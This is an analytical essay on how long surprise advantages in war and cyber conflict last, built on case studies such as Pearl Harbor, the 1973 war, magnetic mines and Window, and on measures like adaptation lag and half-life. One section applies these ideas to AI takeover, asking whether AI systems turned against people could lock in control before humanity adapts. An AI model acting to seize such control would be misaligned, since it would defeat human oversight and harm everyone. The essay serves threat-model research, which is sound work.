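# How Long Surprise Advantages Last, and What That Implies for AI Takeover

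## What a surprise advantage is and when it ends

A surprise advantage is the extra effectiveness that one side in a conflict has because its opponent did not expect, or cannot yet answer, what it is doing. Armies have gained such advantages from unexpected attacks and new weapons, and hackers have gained them from software flaws unknown to others. These advantages tend to fade as opponents work out what is happening and adapt. How quickly they adapt affects whether AI systems that turned against people, using a tactic or weapon nobody had prepared for, could win permanent control before people and other AI systems caught up. A brief lead might be enough if catching up takes years, but the AI systems would have to finish very quickly if it takes weeks. In a podcast summary on AI and nuclear deterrence, Luisa Rodriguez raised the same worry about states, which might face "windows of vulnerability"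 if AI progress outran their ability to adapt.

The incumbent is the established side that faces the surprise, such as an army, a firm's security team, a government or, in the AI case, humanity as a whole. A countermeasure is a change in equipment, tactics or organisation that removes most of the surprise advantage. *Technological Surprise and Resilience in Military Systems* (Kott, 2018) uses a slightly stricter standard, in which countermeasures restore the two sides' original ratio of capabilities. Requiring the removal of only most of the advantage is more practical, because an army can keep losing a few tanks to a weapon it has largely learned to counter.

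The window is the period in which a surprise advantage can still change the outcome, and an attacker can waste it. Cancian (2018) writes in *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* that Germany's first use of poison gas in the First World War had only local effects because the Germans were not ready to exploit the gain before their victims developed countermeasures.

### Surprise about the attack and surprise about the means

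A victim can fail to foresee whether, when or where an attack will come, or what the attacker is able to do. Cancian gives three clear examples of the first kind of failure. In 1941 the United States expected a war with Japan, but not an attack on Pearl Harbor. The Soviet Union expected Germany to attack eventually, but not when it did. In 1950 American commanders knew China was able to intervene in Korea but saw no reason why it would.

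Surprise about capabilities takes several forms. Meir Finkel's *On Flexibility* (2011), a study of how armies recover from surprise, describes two, drawn from the intelligence scholar Efraim Kam. The victim may not know that a weapon exists, as the Americans did not know about the Japanese torpedo at Pearl Harbor. Or it may know about the weapon but misjudge what it will do, as Israel misjudged Egypt's use of the Sagger anti-tank missile in 1973. A new way of fighting can also surprise an enemy. France had more and better tanks than Germany in 1940, but the Germans had worked out how to combine theirs with radios, aircraft and motorised infantry.

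A capability that everyone expects can also arrive early. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) points out that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years ahead of American intelligence estimates. The paper defines a strategic technological surprise by its consequences, whether or not anyone intended it. Such a surprise invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a whole strategic domain and forces a major response.

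The two sorts of surprise end differently. A secret about time and place is out once the attack begins, but the victim stays in disarray until it gets its forces moving. A secret capability can still give an advantage after the victim discovers it. German tank crews who had met the Soviet T-34 in the summer of 1941 knew about it, but their own tanks could still do little against it.

*Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) makes a related distinction. Some surprises are so complete that the attacker faces no opponent for a while, and a weak attacker can then do things it could never do in a fight. Others only make the attacker more effective against an opponent who is fighting back. The paper's main case, the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, also shows how the categories overlap. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year beforehand,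 but officers dismissed it because they thought Hamas couldn't carry it out. A misjudgment about means thus produced the surprise about whether an attack would come.

### Four stages of adaptation

The adaptation lag is the time from the first use of an advantage to a widely fielded countermeasure. It is the sum of four stages: noticing that something is wrong, understanding the cause, devising a countermeasure, and getting it to the people who need it. This division follows the existing literature fairly closely. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), written for the US Army, separates noticing from a later stage of "sense-making". Kott, working from historical cases, finds that armies which recover well recognise the surprise, look for weaknesses in the new weapon, settle on a few responses that seem to work, then spread them to every unit. Kott adds that these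 steps often overlap, and that an army usually has to fall back or accept worse results while it takes them.

To see how the time adds up, suppose an army acquires a drone that steers by comparing its camera picture with a stored map, so jamming satellite signals doesn't affect it. The first working batch arrives on 1 November and sits in a warehouse until 1 March, when the army first uses it in battle.

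For two weeks the defenders blame their losses on faulty jammers. On 15 March a staff officer sees that losses have risen just as much where the jammers work perfectly, which completes the noticing. Soldiers then recover a nearly intact drone, and by 12 April engineers have found its camera and map and understand how it flies. They try smoke and netting, then develop a cheap laser that dazzles the camera. The first battalion gets it on 24 May. A factory then has to make thousands of lasers, trucks have to deliver them, and crews have to learn to use them, so it takes until 1 October for four in five of the exposed units to have one.

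The adaptation lag is 214 days, of which noticing took 14, understanding 28, devising 42 and fielding 130. It took until 1 August for half the exposed units to have a laser, 69 days after a working countermeasure first existed.

The numbers are made up, but each stage has held up real armies. In North Africa in 1941 the Germans turned their 88 mm anti-aircraft gun on British tanks, and the British remained unaware of it for several months, by Kott's account. That is a failure of noticing. Understanding can stall when the right diagnosis embarrasses someone. American submarine torpedoes in the Second World War ran too deep and often failed to explode, and Cancian describes how senior officers blamed the crews while the design engineers denied that anything was wrong. It took years to acknowledge and fix the faults. (No enemy trick was involved, which makes the delay more striking.)

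Devising seems to be the stage where clever individuals help most. In October 1973, after new Syrian SA-6 missiles had surprised the Israeli air force, a scientist at the arms maker Rafael quickly found a way to jam the missiles' radars. Fielding depends much more on organisation. The British in North Africa already had excellent anti-aircraft guns, but what Kott calls an "inflexible regimental culture" kept them from using the guns against German tanks. When Afghan guerrillas began firing American Stinger missiles at Soviet helicopters in 1986, Soviet forces took about 18 months to adapt, and Kott blames much of the delay on junior officers who lacked initiative.

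*Adaptation War* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, finds that Western powers still have a gap between recognising a problem, identifying a solution and putting it into use.

### Why "how long did it last?" has several answers

Measuring how long a surprise advantage lasts requires choosing when to start and stop the clock. The clock can start when the attacker first has the advantage or when the attacker first uses it. It can stop when the first countermeasure works, when most of the incumbent's forces have that countermeasure, or when the extra effect is gone. If the extra losses in the drone example end completely on 1 January, these choices give six different durations.

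| Clock starts | First countermeasure (24 May) | General fielding (1 October) | Effect gone (1 January) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession (1 November) | 204 days | 334 days | 426 days |
| First use (1 March) | 84 days | 214 days | 306 days |

The same drone kept its advantage for twelve weeks or for fourteen months, and both figures are correct. Historical sources seldom specify which kind of figure they give. Cancian, for example, credits the Japanese Zero fighter with about a year of air dominance, until the Allies developed "better tactics and aircraft". That single figure covers both tactics, which pilots can learn in weeks, and new aircraft, which have to be built in a factory.

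The differences are larger for cyber attacks, because the victim may not notice the first use. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the US National Security Agency exploited a software flaw known as EternalBlue from at least 2012, and the flaw was neither publicly disclosed nor fixed until 2017. The advantage lasted about five years from first use, but defenders seem to have responded quickly if we count from disclosure, because nearly all of the delay came before they noticed the problem.

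Codebreaking can stay secret even while it is being used. The British read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine and used what they learned sparingly so the Germans would not suspect. They did not declassify the machine they used to break the code until the mid-1970s.

A side that possesses an advantage can lose it before using it. During the Second World War the Germans tested chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar, then dropped the programme for fear that the British would find out about it. The British developed chaff anyway and used it against German radar. The National Academies tell the story as a warning against shelving research. It also shows that understanding a weapon is only one stage in countering it, since the Germans knew how chaff worked and still had no countermeasure ready.

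For a defender, the most useful duration is usually the adaptation lag, the time from first use to general fielding. An attacker deciding whether to wait cares more about the time from possession. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for a different interval, the time between a capability's first appearance in leading AI models and its wide availability.

### Half-life as a measure

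An advantage usually shrinks gradually. Its half-life is the time it takes for its extra effect to fall by half. Start and stop dates don't show this decline because they only mark when the advantage is present or absent.

Take an army that normally loses 10 vehicles a week and loses 50 a week once its enemy introduces a new weapon. The extra effect is 40 vehicles a week. With a half-life of eight weeks, it falls to 20 after eight weeks, 10 after sixteen and 5 after twenty-four. In general, if the extra effect starts at E₀ and the half-life is h, the effect remaining after time t is

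E(t) = E₀ × (1/2)^(t/h).

The calculation can also give the half-life from recorded losses. If the extra losses dropped from 40 a week to 5 over twenty-four weeks, they halved three times, so the half-life is eight weeks. Removing 90% of an effect takes about 3.3 half-lives, or roughly 27 weeks in this example.

Over its whole life, this weapon destroys about 460 extra vehicles (40 × 8 ÷ 0.693, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), half of them in the first eight weeks. An attacker that holds back at the start, or needs time to organise after the first attack, therefore loses the most valuable part of its advantage.

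The formula assumes that an advantage declines smoothly from the first day, but real ones often don't. The hypothetical drone kept its full effect for 84 days, because nobody had a countermeasure, and then lost it as the lasers arrived. Half the units had lasers by 1 August, so the extra losses halved about 153 days after first use. A smooth curve fitted to that figure would badly understate the damage in the spring. A half-life is useful for comparing advantages that lasted hours with ones that lasted years, but it describes the first few weeks of any one advantage poorly.

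### AI takeover, decisive strategic advantage and lock-in time

AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future that people did not grant and cannot take back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader term, loss of control, for AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible", and it notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Only the cases where regaining control is impossible are takeovers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also separates the two outcomes, because people can still contain and recover from an extremely costly incident.

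"Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) applies the term to an actor that can turn its lead in AI into a lasting global lead, though *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a small lead would be enough.

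Lock-in time is the time an attacker needs to make its gains irreversible. A surprise advantage can produce a takeover only if the lock-in time fits inside the window. Only the work that people would notice has to fit, because preparations that nobody detects don't prompt the incumbent to adapt. If the army with the invented drone had needed ten weeks of open fighting to win for good, it would have finished two weeks before the first battalion received a laser. If it had needed a year, it would have fought the last two months without any advantage from the drone.

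## How long the shock of an unexpected attack lasts

When an attack comes at an unexpected time or place, the disorder it causes usually lasts hours or days, and in the worst cases weeks. Attackers have often kept the initiative for months after that, and many still lost the war.

### Fighting without an opponent

Building on the work of Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy and intelligence, Wirtz explains in *Theory of Surprise* why complete surprise leaves an attacker without an opponent for a while. An enemy who doesn't know that an attack has begun isn't trying to stop it, so the attacker faces only practical problems. Wirtz quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak, who says war then becomes "mere administration". For example, a commander can work out when a column will reach a town from its vehicles' speed alone, without allowing for roadblocks, blown bridges or artillery.

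A dozen commandos who would make no difference at the front can affect the course of a battle if they appear without warning at a command post far behind the lines. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, thought the drawbacks of surprise generally outweighed its benefits, since secrecy gets in the way of planning and diversions use up troops. Wirtz replies that Clausewitz was explaining how two active opponents fight, whereas complete surprise leaves only one side active.

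The effect is brief because it depends on the victim doing nothing. On 11 September 2001, passengers on the fourth hijacked airliner learned from phone calls what was probably going to happen to them, and they stopped the hijackers from reaching their target. There were too few hijackers to control the passengers once they knew they were in a fight.

Handel also tried to explain why such attacks keep surprising strong countries. The weaker side has the most to gain from surprise, because it expects to lose a straightforward fight. But Handel saw a paradox: "the greater the risk, the less likely it seems." A plan that works only if the enemy fails to react looks reckless to that enemy, who then discounts any evidence of it.

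The historical record fits this well. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), a study of surprise and deception in war from 1914 to 1968, found at least some fairly specific warning in every case. False alarms made real warnings easier to ignore. They came before 17 of 102 surprise attacks, but before only 3 of 61 operations that surprised nobody. (In at least five of the 17, some of the "false" warnings had been right, but the attacker had postponed.) Betts's *Surprise Attack* (1982) describes wars that began after leaders had repeatedly passed up chances to respond to clear warnings. Betts thinks the main problem was that leaders didn't believe the intelligence they received, not that they received too little.

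Wirtz concludes that those who rely on surprise might win a battle but rarely win the war. I would expect this even if surprise worked very well, because strong countries can usually use slower and more predictable methods. The countries that gamble on surprise tend to be weak, and they are still weak when the victim recovers. Desperation also makes them poor judges of their own plans. In 1968, the communists launched the Tet offensive to start an uprising in South Vietnam. American analysts had dismissed reports of this plan because they thought, correctly, that the population wouldn't rebel.

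### Dupuy's three-day model

Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer who became a military historian, built models of land combat in which surprise multiplies the combat power of the side that achieves it. The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016) explains that he divided surprise into complete, substantial and minor, and left it to the analyst to judge which had occurred. In his simpler model, published in 1990, complete surprise multiplies combat power by 2.20 and minor surprise by 1.10. A 1977 version reached almost the same totals (about 2.24 and 1.10) by adjusting the two sides' vulnerability and mobility. Dupuy also held that surprise reduces the attacker's casualties, increases the defender's and speeds up the advance.

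The effect lasts three days and falls by a third each day. This probably means that the excess over 1 shrinks in equal steps, so complete surprise adds 1.2 on the first day, 0.8 on the second and 0.4 on the third.

| Day | Complete surprise | Minor surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

(If the excess instead fell by a third of whatever remained, the multiplier would still be about 1.36 on the fourth day, which doesn't fit a three-day limit.)

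Suppose 10,000 attackers completely surprise 20,000 equally good defenders, and ignore any help the defenders get from terrain or trenches. On the first day the attackers fight like 22,000 men and have a slight edge. On the second they fight like 18,000 and are weaker than the defenders. By the fourth day the effect of surprise is gone and they fight like 10,000. Surprise helps the attackers for three days but makes them the stronger side only on the first. Half of the total benefit comes on that first day, and the half-life of the benefit is about a day and a half.

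These values look more precise than they are. Dupuy chose them by judgement, after comparing the outcomes of real battles with those his models gave, and he never tested them against his data. Christopher Lawrence, the president of the Dupuy Institute, later worked on a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment that compared surprise with two other advantages, knowing more than the enemy and having better information. According to Woodford, in *Dupuy’s Verities*, both of these increased combat power, though perhaps by less than the literature implied, and surprise increased it more. Knowing more seemed to help mainly by keeping an army from being surprised itself. Woodford calls the results tentative and says nobody has funded a follow-up. They support Dupuy's view that surprise matters a great deal, but they concern only the size of the advantage, so the three-day decline remains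 his estimate.

An independent analysis by Schwartz (1990), *A Theory and Model for the Planning of Land Combat*, found a much smaller effect in a US Army database of 260 battles fought between 1937 and 1982. Against fortified defences, attackers succeeded 77% of the time with surprise and 72% without it. The figures were 78% and 74% against defences prepared over about a day, and 58% and 52% against hasty defences. Surprise was not a statistically significant predictor of success at the usual threshold, either on its own or in a model that accounted for the defender's preparations and the ratio of tanks.

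The comparison includes only 34 attacks with surprise, so it could easily miss a real effect. Many of the battles probably lasted longer than three days, which would dilute a short advantage. Commanders may also try hardest for surprise when they expect to lose without it, in which case the comparison would understate how much it helped. Still, if surprise doubled an attacker's combat power, a gain of four to six percentage points seems very low.

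### Three attacks compared

Dupuy's model describes only the disorder that follows an attack. The attacker may keep the initiative for longer, still choosing where and when to fight, and may win or lose the war for other reasons. In the three best-known surprise attacks of the twentieth century, the disorder and the initiative lasted for different lengths of time. The figures are approximate because disorder has no clear end date.

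| Attack | Worst of the disorder | Attacker kept the initiative | Result of the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Hours | Six months | Japan lost |
| Invasion of the Soviet Union, June 1941 | Several weeks | Five and a half months | Germany lost |
| Syrian attack on the Golan Heights, October 1973 | About two days | About two days | Syria lost ground |
| Egyptian attack in Sinai, October 1973 | Two to three days | Eight days | Israel won the fighting; Egypt later regained Sinai by treaty |

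The Americans at Pearl Harbor began to recover during the attack. Wirtz writes that the first wave of Japanese aircraft apparently suffered few casualties. By the time the second wave left, about two hours later, Japan had lost 29 aircraft, even though the first wave had damaged the island's defences. American commanders in the Philippines were slower to react. They had about nine hours' notice that the war had started, but Japanese bombers still caught many of their best aircraft on the ground.

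Japan then kept the initiative for six months and took Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Surprise explains only part of this. Japan had stronger forces in the region, and the American battleships it had disabled remained out of action after the shock wore off. Dupuy's multiplier returns to 1 after three days, but the losses from those days remain. In June 1942 the Japanese navy relied on surprise again at Midway, but American intelligence had discovered the plan. Japan lost four aircraft carriers and was on the defensive for most of the rest of the war.

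The German invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 fits a three-day model worst. Stalin had abundant warning, but in Betts's account he believed he could prevent the attack by not taking defensive measures that might look provocative. On the first day the Germans destroyed well over a thousand Soviet aircraft, most of them on the ground. That evening Moscow ordered a general counter-offensive, although some of the armies meant to carry it out had lost contact with their headquarters. The Germans took Minsk within a week and surrounded several Soviet armies nearby. Soviet forces in Ukraine, however, held together better and launched large tank counter-attacks within days.

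Weeks of disorder across a whole front can be consistent with Dupuy's multiplier, which applies to a single engagement. German columns kept meeting units that had not fought yet and had little idea where the enemy was, so the same invasion could produce many local surprises. It could also produce new large ones. Whaley lists the German operation against Kiev in late August 1941, two months after the invasion began, as a separate case.

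Germany kept the initiative until 5 December, when the Red Army counter-attacked outside Moscow. Much of that success came from German skill and experience, and from the damage Stalin's purges had done to the Soviet officer corps. Surprise also gave Germany a very good start. But the German plan depended on the Soviet Union collapsing within a few months, and the country was too large to defeat before it could raise new armies. On 11 August Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

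The October 1973 war comes closest to Dupuy's three days. Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October, while Israel's reservists, who made up most of its army, were still at home. The Syrians nearly broke through on the Golan Heights on the first night. Israeli reserve units began to arrive within a day, counter-attacked on 8 October and pushed the Syrians back to the pre-war line by 10 October.

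In Sinai the small Israeli tank force near the Suez Canal lost more than half its tanks in the first day, and a hurried counter-attack on 8 October failed badly. By then the reserves had arrived and the Israelis were no longer in disarray, but they couldn't dislodge the Egyptians. Egypt kept the initiative until 14 October, when it sent its tanks beyond the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles and lost more than 200 tanks. Israeli troops began to cross the canal the next night.

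### How quickly Israel adjusted to the missiles

The Israeli reserves ended the initial shock of the attack, but were then surprised by Egypt's weapons. Egyptian infantry had large numbers of Sagger anti-tank missiles, which Israel had misjudged. The operator steered the missile with a small joystick, through a thin wire that unwound behind the missile as it flew. At long range, it took more than twenty seconds to reach its target.

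Tank crews learned to use that delay to shout a warning over the radio, swerve or reverse into cover, and fire at the place where the operator was probably hiding, because an operator who ducked lost control of the missile. Crews worked out these drills, which began with watching for the launch, and passed them on within the first few days of fighting. Commanders also began to send infantry, mortars and artillery with the tanks to keep the missile operators under fire. This took longer because the units had to be found, moved and taught to work together. The Sagger went on destroying tanks until the end of the war, but Israeli crews broadly understood the danger after about a week.

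Israel needed more time to deal with the anti-aircraft missiles. It lost about a hundred aircraft in the war, roughly half of them in the first few days. Pilots changed their routes and dropped chaff, and Rafael's jamming method helped against the SA-6. Over the canal, though, the army helped most. Israeli troops who crossed from 16 October onwards destroyed missile batteries or forced them to move, which opened a gap for the aircraft. By that measure, Israel took ten days or more to adapt, and it had to win a land battle first.

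The air force could not fully counter the anti-aircraft missiles on its own until June 1982, when it used decoy drones, heavy jamming and radar-homing missiles to destroy most of Syria's missile batteries in Lebanon in a single afternoon. Israel recovered from the surprise attack in two or three days and from the Sagger in about a week. Countering the anti-aircraft missiles took either ten days or nearly nine years, depending on what counts as a countermeasure.

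### First battles and whole wars

Three attacks are too few to generalise from, and Whaley has by far the largest collection of cases. In his tables, attackers who achieved surprise lost 7 of 92 battles (8%), while those without it lost 32 of 56 (57%). After Whaley removed the most extreme tenth of the cases, attackers with surprise inflicted 5.3 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 1.1 for attackers without it. With the extreme cases included, the ratio for attackers with surprise rises to 14.5, largely because of a few mass surrenders.

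Troop numbers mattered less when the attacker had surprise. In the battles after the First World War, the 18 most successful surprise attackers had on average only 1.2 times the defender's strength, whereas military planners had traditionally wanted three times as many troops as the defender before attacking.

The way Whaley chose his cases probably exaggerates these huge effects. He tried to find every strategic surprise or deception that opened a war, campaign or major battle in sixteen wars, which gave him 68 cases. He then added 47 smaller examples, which he did not draw as a statistical sample. He also added 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception, and he warns that such operations are "grossly under-represented".

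Whaley's attackers without surprise also seem to have failed unusually often. Even excluding the First World War, they lost 20 of 34 battles, while such attackers in Schwartz's database won more often than they lost against all three kinds of defensive position. Much of the difference Whaley found between attacks with and without surprise may therefore come from the failed attacks he happened to include.

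Whaley's introduction to the 2007 reprint also says that very uneven casualties, or results far from what people expected, are clues that surprise or deception was present. That is a sensible way to look for hidden deception. But if those clues helped him decide which battles to examine closely, some of the link he found between surprise and uneven casualties comes from how he chose the battles.

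Whaley scored battles and campaigns, so his figures don't measure who won the wars. Many of the surprises he studied were Allied operations late in the Second World War, by armies that were already winning. The cases in Betts are more useful here because most opened a war or a new front. They include the German attack in the West in 1940, the invasion of the Soviet Union, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956, 1967 and 1973.

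In all seven, the attacker did well at first. Only Israel in 1967 won quickly and then kept most of its gains for years. Germany defeated France in 1940 but lost the larger war, and Japan lost too. North Korea took Seoul in three days but ended the war roughly where it had started. Israel won the fighting in Sinai in 1956 and then withdrew under American pressure. Egypt lost on the battlefield in 1973, though the attack helped it get Sinai back. One clear success in seven is consistent with Wirtz's view that surprise rarely wins wars. But the list includes only famous surprises, so it can't show how many attacks failed because the victim saw them coming.

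Victims of surprise attacks don't always recover. *Overcoming the Effects of a Surprise Attack* (Laaneste, 2020) compares three countries that did (South Korea in 1950, Egypt in 1956 and Israel in 1973) with three that did not (Egypt in 1967, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in Crimea in 2014). The even split reflects the choice of cases, so it doesn't show how often victims recover.

The victims that recovered had help or reserves that arrived in time. American troops saved South Korea, American and Soviet pressure rescued Egypt in 1956, and in 1973 Israel could mobilise much of its army within a couple of days. The others did not have enough time to recover. Russia seized and annexed Crimea in about three weeks, against almost no armed resistance. In 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours and reached the Suez Canal within four days.

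## How long new weapons kept their edge in the two World Wars

Countering a new weapon usually takes longer than recovering from a surprise attack. In five of six well-known cases from the two World Wars, the victims found at least a partial countermeasure within days, and in the sixth they took about four months. Good countermeasures took between a few weeks and about eight months to reach most of the people who needed them, and in one case they never did.

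The fielding dates below are approximate, since it is rarely clear on which day most of a force had what it needed.

| Weapon | First use | First working countermeasure | General fielding | Advantage that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | 22 April 1915 | Wet cloths, within days | Gas hoods, early July 1915 | Other gases needed new protection |
| Massed tanks at Cambrai | 20 November 1917 | Field guns, the same day | Never complete | Tanks broke through again in August 1918 |
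| German magnetic mines | September 1939 | Sweeping from the air, January 1940 | Spring 1940 | Mines with new kinds of fuse |
| British radar-confusing foil ("Window") | 24 July 1943 | New way of directing fighters, 27 July | Tactics by late August 1943, new radar by early 1944 | Some, especially against anti-aircraft guns |
| German acoustic torpedo | 20 September 1943 | Towed noisemakers, late September | Autumn 1943 | Occasional sinkings until 1945 |
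| V-1 flying bomb | 13 June 1944 | Fighters, within days | Coastal guns, mid-July to late August 1944 | Little by September |

### Four quick answers, some of them incomplete

At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. The gas broke two divisions and left a gap about four miles wide, but the Germans had too few reserves to exploit it. During a second gas attack two days later, some Canadian soldiers breathed through wet cloths, which helped a little because chlorine dissolves in water. By 6 July, eleven weeks after the first attack, every British soldier in France had a flannel hood soaked in chemicals that neutralised chlorine.

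The hoods ended chlorine's advantage in less than three months, but gas in general remained a problem until the end of the war. Phosgene reacted poorly with the chemicals in the first hoods, so the British had to add another chemical. Mustard gas, which the Germans introduced in July 1917, burned the skin as well as the lungs. It injured more British soldiers than all other gases combined, even though the British had good masks by then.

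Tanks had been in use for fourteen months when the British attacked at Cambrai in November 1917. The British surprised the Germans by using hundreds of them at once and by opening artillery fire without the usual ranging shots. In places they advanced about five miles in a day, roughly as far as they had in more than three months at Passchendaele. But by evening 179 of the 378 fighting tanks were out of action. German field guns had destroyed dozens, and many others had broken down or got stuck. The Germans counter-attacked ten days later and recovered much of the ground.

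Whether the Germans had a countermeasure to the tank depends on how strictly the term is defined. Their field guns could destroy tanks, and their infantry received an anti-tank rifle in 1918. Yet massed tanks helped to break the German line again at Amiens on 8 August 1918. More than 400 went into action that day, and only six were still fit to fight four days later, mainly because of damage, breakdowns and exhausted crews. The tanks' unreliability limited their advantage about as much as anything the Germans did.

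The acoustic torpedo, which steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers, met a much faster response. German submarines used it against two Atlantic convoys in September 1943, and six merchant ships and three escorts sank in the battle. According to Legion Magazine, the Canadian navy started work on a noisemaker on 21 September, tested it at sea the next day and was distributing 400 sets within days. Ships towed the device, which was made of pipes that rattled and attracted the torpedo. The British had their own, more cumbersome version.

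This was possible because the Allies had expected such a torpedo, as Family Heritage's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs* notes. The Germans overestimated its success. Their submarine commanders claimed twelve escorts, and Admiral Dönitz concluded that attacks on convoys were feasible again. The torpedo remained dangerous but didn't restore the submarines' earlier success. By October 1943 the secret monthly report of the Royal Australian Navy (1943) had a section on it, so news of the weapon had reached Australia within weeks.

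Britain also knew about the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft with an explosive warhead, well before the first one landed on 13 June 1944. Fighters began shooting V-1s down within days. The anti-aircraft guns did badly at first, partly because they stood inland, where fighters chasing V-1s got in the way. In mid-July the British moved hundreds of guns to the coast in a few days, so that guns and fighters could operate in separate areas. New American radar, aiming computers and shells that exploded near their target also made the guns more effective. The guns destroyed about 17% of their targets in the first week after the move and 74% in the last week of August. On 28 August more than ninety V-1s approached the coast and only four reached London. Allied troops overran the launching sites in France soon afterwards.

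### The magnetic mine

Early in September 1939, German submarines began laying mines set off by a ship's magnetism. Ordinary mines floated on cables and exploded when a ship hit them, and minesweepers cleared them by cutting the cables. Magnetic mines lay on the seabed and had no cable to cut. Britain began the war with 36 fleet minesweepers and 40 minesweeping trawlers, by Vernon Link's count, but none could sweep the new mines.

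The navy noticed the problem fairly quickly. History of War's *Clearing the Coasts* describes ships sinking in waters that minesweepers had searched repeatedly, which suggested something other than the usual mines. Magnetic mines were an obvious possibility because Britain had used them itself in 1918 and had a new model in 1939.

Working out how the magnetic mines were triggered took much longer. Britain's own mines contained a coil that responded to a changing magnetic field. Trench Art's *How Britain Beat Germany’s Magnetic Sea Mines* explains that the German ones used a needle. A needle responds to the strength and direction of the field, so a sweep designed for one type might not set off the other. The navy needed to know how strong a field would trigger the German mine, and in which direction, but it had no mine to examine. In November, mines of all kinds sank 27 Allied and neutral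 ships.

The Germans then began dropping magnetic mines from aircraft. At about ten o'clock on the night of 22 November (the Australian War Memorial, unlike other accounts, says 23 November), sentries at Shoeburyness in the Thames Estuary saw something fall into shallow water. According to *Fighting the Secret Weapons*, they mistook it for a parachutist and waded out, but the tide forced them back. Soon after midnight, the Admiralty sent for Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry, a mine specialist, and he and his team disarmed the mine on the mud that afternoon. The physicist Albert Wood and two assistants took the fuse apart at Portsmouth.

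The navy went more than ten weeks without knowing how the mine worked, then learned most of what it needed within a couple of days of finding one. One way it could then protect ships was degaussing, which meant running an electric cable around the hull and using the current to cancel most of the ship's magnetic field. British scientists had measured the magnetism of ships before the war, and this work laid the foundation for degaussing, according to The Engineer's *November 1945 how Britain went on the offensive with magnetic mines*.

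The other way was to set the mines off deliberately. By the first week of December, the War Cabinet was hearing of good progress on a magnetic sweep, according to *Merchant shipping still continued despite German mines off the British East coast* (2025). Ships eventually towed long floating cables and sent pulses of current through them. In the meantime, the air force fitted a large electrified ring to a Wellington bomber, which flew low over the water and exploded its first mine on 8 January 1940.

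Fielding the countermeasure took until the spring because thousands of ships needed either cables or a quicker but temporary treatment. Noticing and understanding the weapon took about eleven weeks from the first ship lost on 10 September, devising the countermeasure took about seven more, and fielding it took roughly another three months.

Mines sank 33 ships in December, 21 in January, 15 in February and 14 in March. That is a half-life of about two months from the December peak. The estimate is rough because the counts include ordinary mines, and sinkings also depended on how many mines the Germans had and how often they could lay them. The Germans later introduced mines triggered by sound and, in 1944, mines triggered by the change in water pressure beneath a passing ship. Each type also required a new kind of sweep.

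### Window over Hamburg

Window was the British name for chaff, strips of metallised paper that bombers dropped in bundles. German night defences in early 1943 depended on radar at almost every step. One ground radar followed a single bomber while another followed a fighter, and a ground controller steered the fighter until its own small radar could find the target. Many anti-aircraft guns and searchlights also relied on radar. A bomber dropping a bundle a minute filled the screens with false echoes that operators couldn't tell from aircraft.

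Window was ready long before its first use. The British chiefs of staff approved it in April 1942, then withdrew permission because German bombers might use it against British radar. By October, British intelligence was certain that the Germans understood the principle anyway. The arguments continued until July 1943, when the chiefs of staff estimated that using Window from 1 April would have saved 286 bombers and their crews. The estimate was probably too high, since earlier Air Staff calculations assumed that defences without working radar would shoot down nothing.

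On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg and twelve failed to return, a loss rate of 1.5%, compared with 6.1% on the previous six heavy raids on the city. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly. During a raid on Essen the next night, the Germans realised what was happening.

The defenders thus took about a day to notice and understand the problem, and two more to devise a first response. By 27 July, ground controllers had stopped trying to guide each fighter to one bomber. They instead broadcast a running commentary on the position and height of the whole bomber stream, and pilots looked for targets themselves. The new method achieved little that night, but two nights later the fighters probably made nearly a hundred interceptions.

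| Raids | Share of bombers that failed to return |
|---|---|
| Ruhr campaign, March to July 1943 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24 July | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 4.1% |
| Berlin, 23 August | 7.7% |
| Kassel, 22 October | 7.6% |
| Berlin and other German cities, November 1943 to March 1944 | 5.2% |

Over Hamburg, the reduction in losses halved in about seven days when measured against earlier Hamburg raids, or about four when measured against the Ruhr campaign. Losses also rose for other reasons, since they usually increased when bombers kept returning to one city, and the last of these four raids flew into violent thunderstorms. The British still had time to do enormous damage, killing roughly 40,000 people, most of them in the firestorm on the night of 27 July.

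The Germans were lucky to have already begun using another tactic, called Wild Boar, that needed no radar to find the bombers. Single-engined day fighters flew over burning cities, where their pilots could see the bombers against the light. Hajo Herrmann, a bomber pilot, had proposed it on 27 June, according to Weapons and Warfare, and Historic Wings (2012) dates the first mission to 3 July, three weeks before Window. After Hamburg the Germans expanded Wild Boar and brought their twin-engined night fighters into the same free-for-all.

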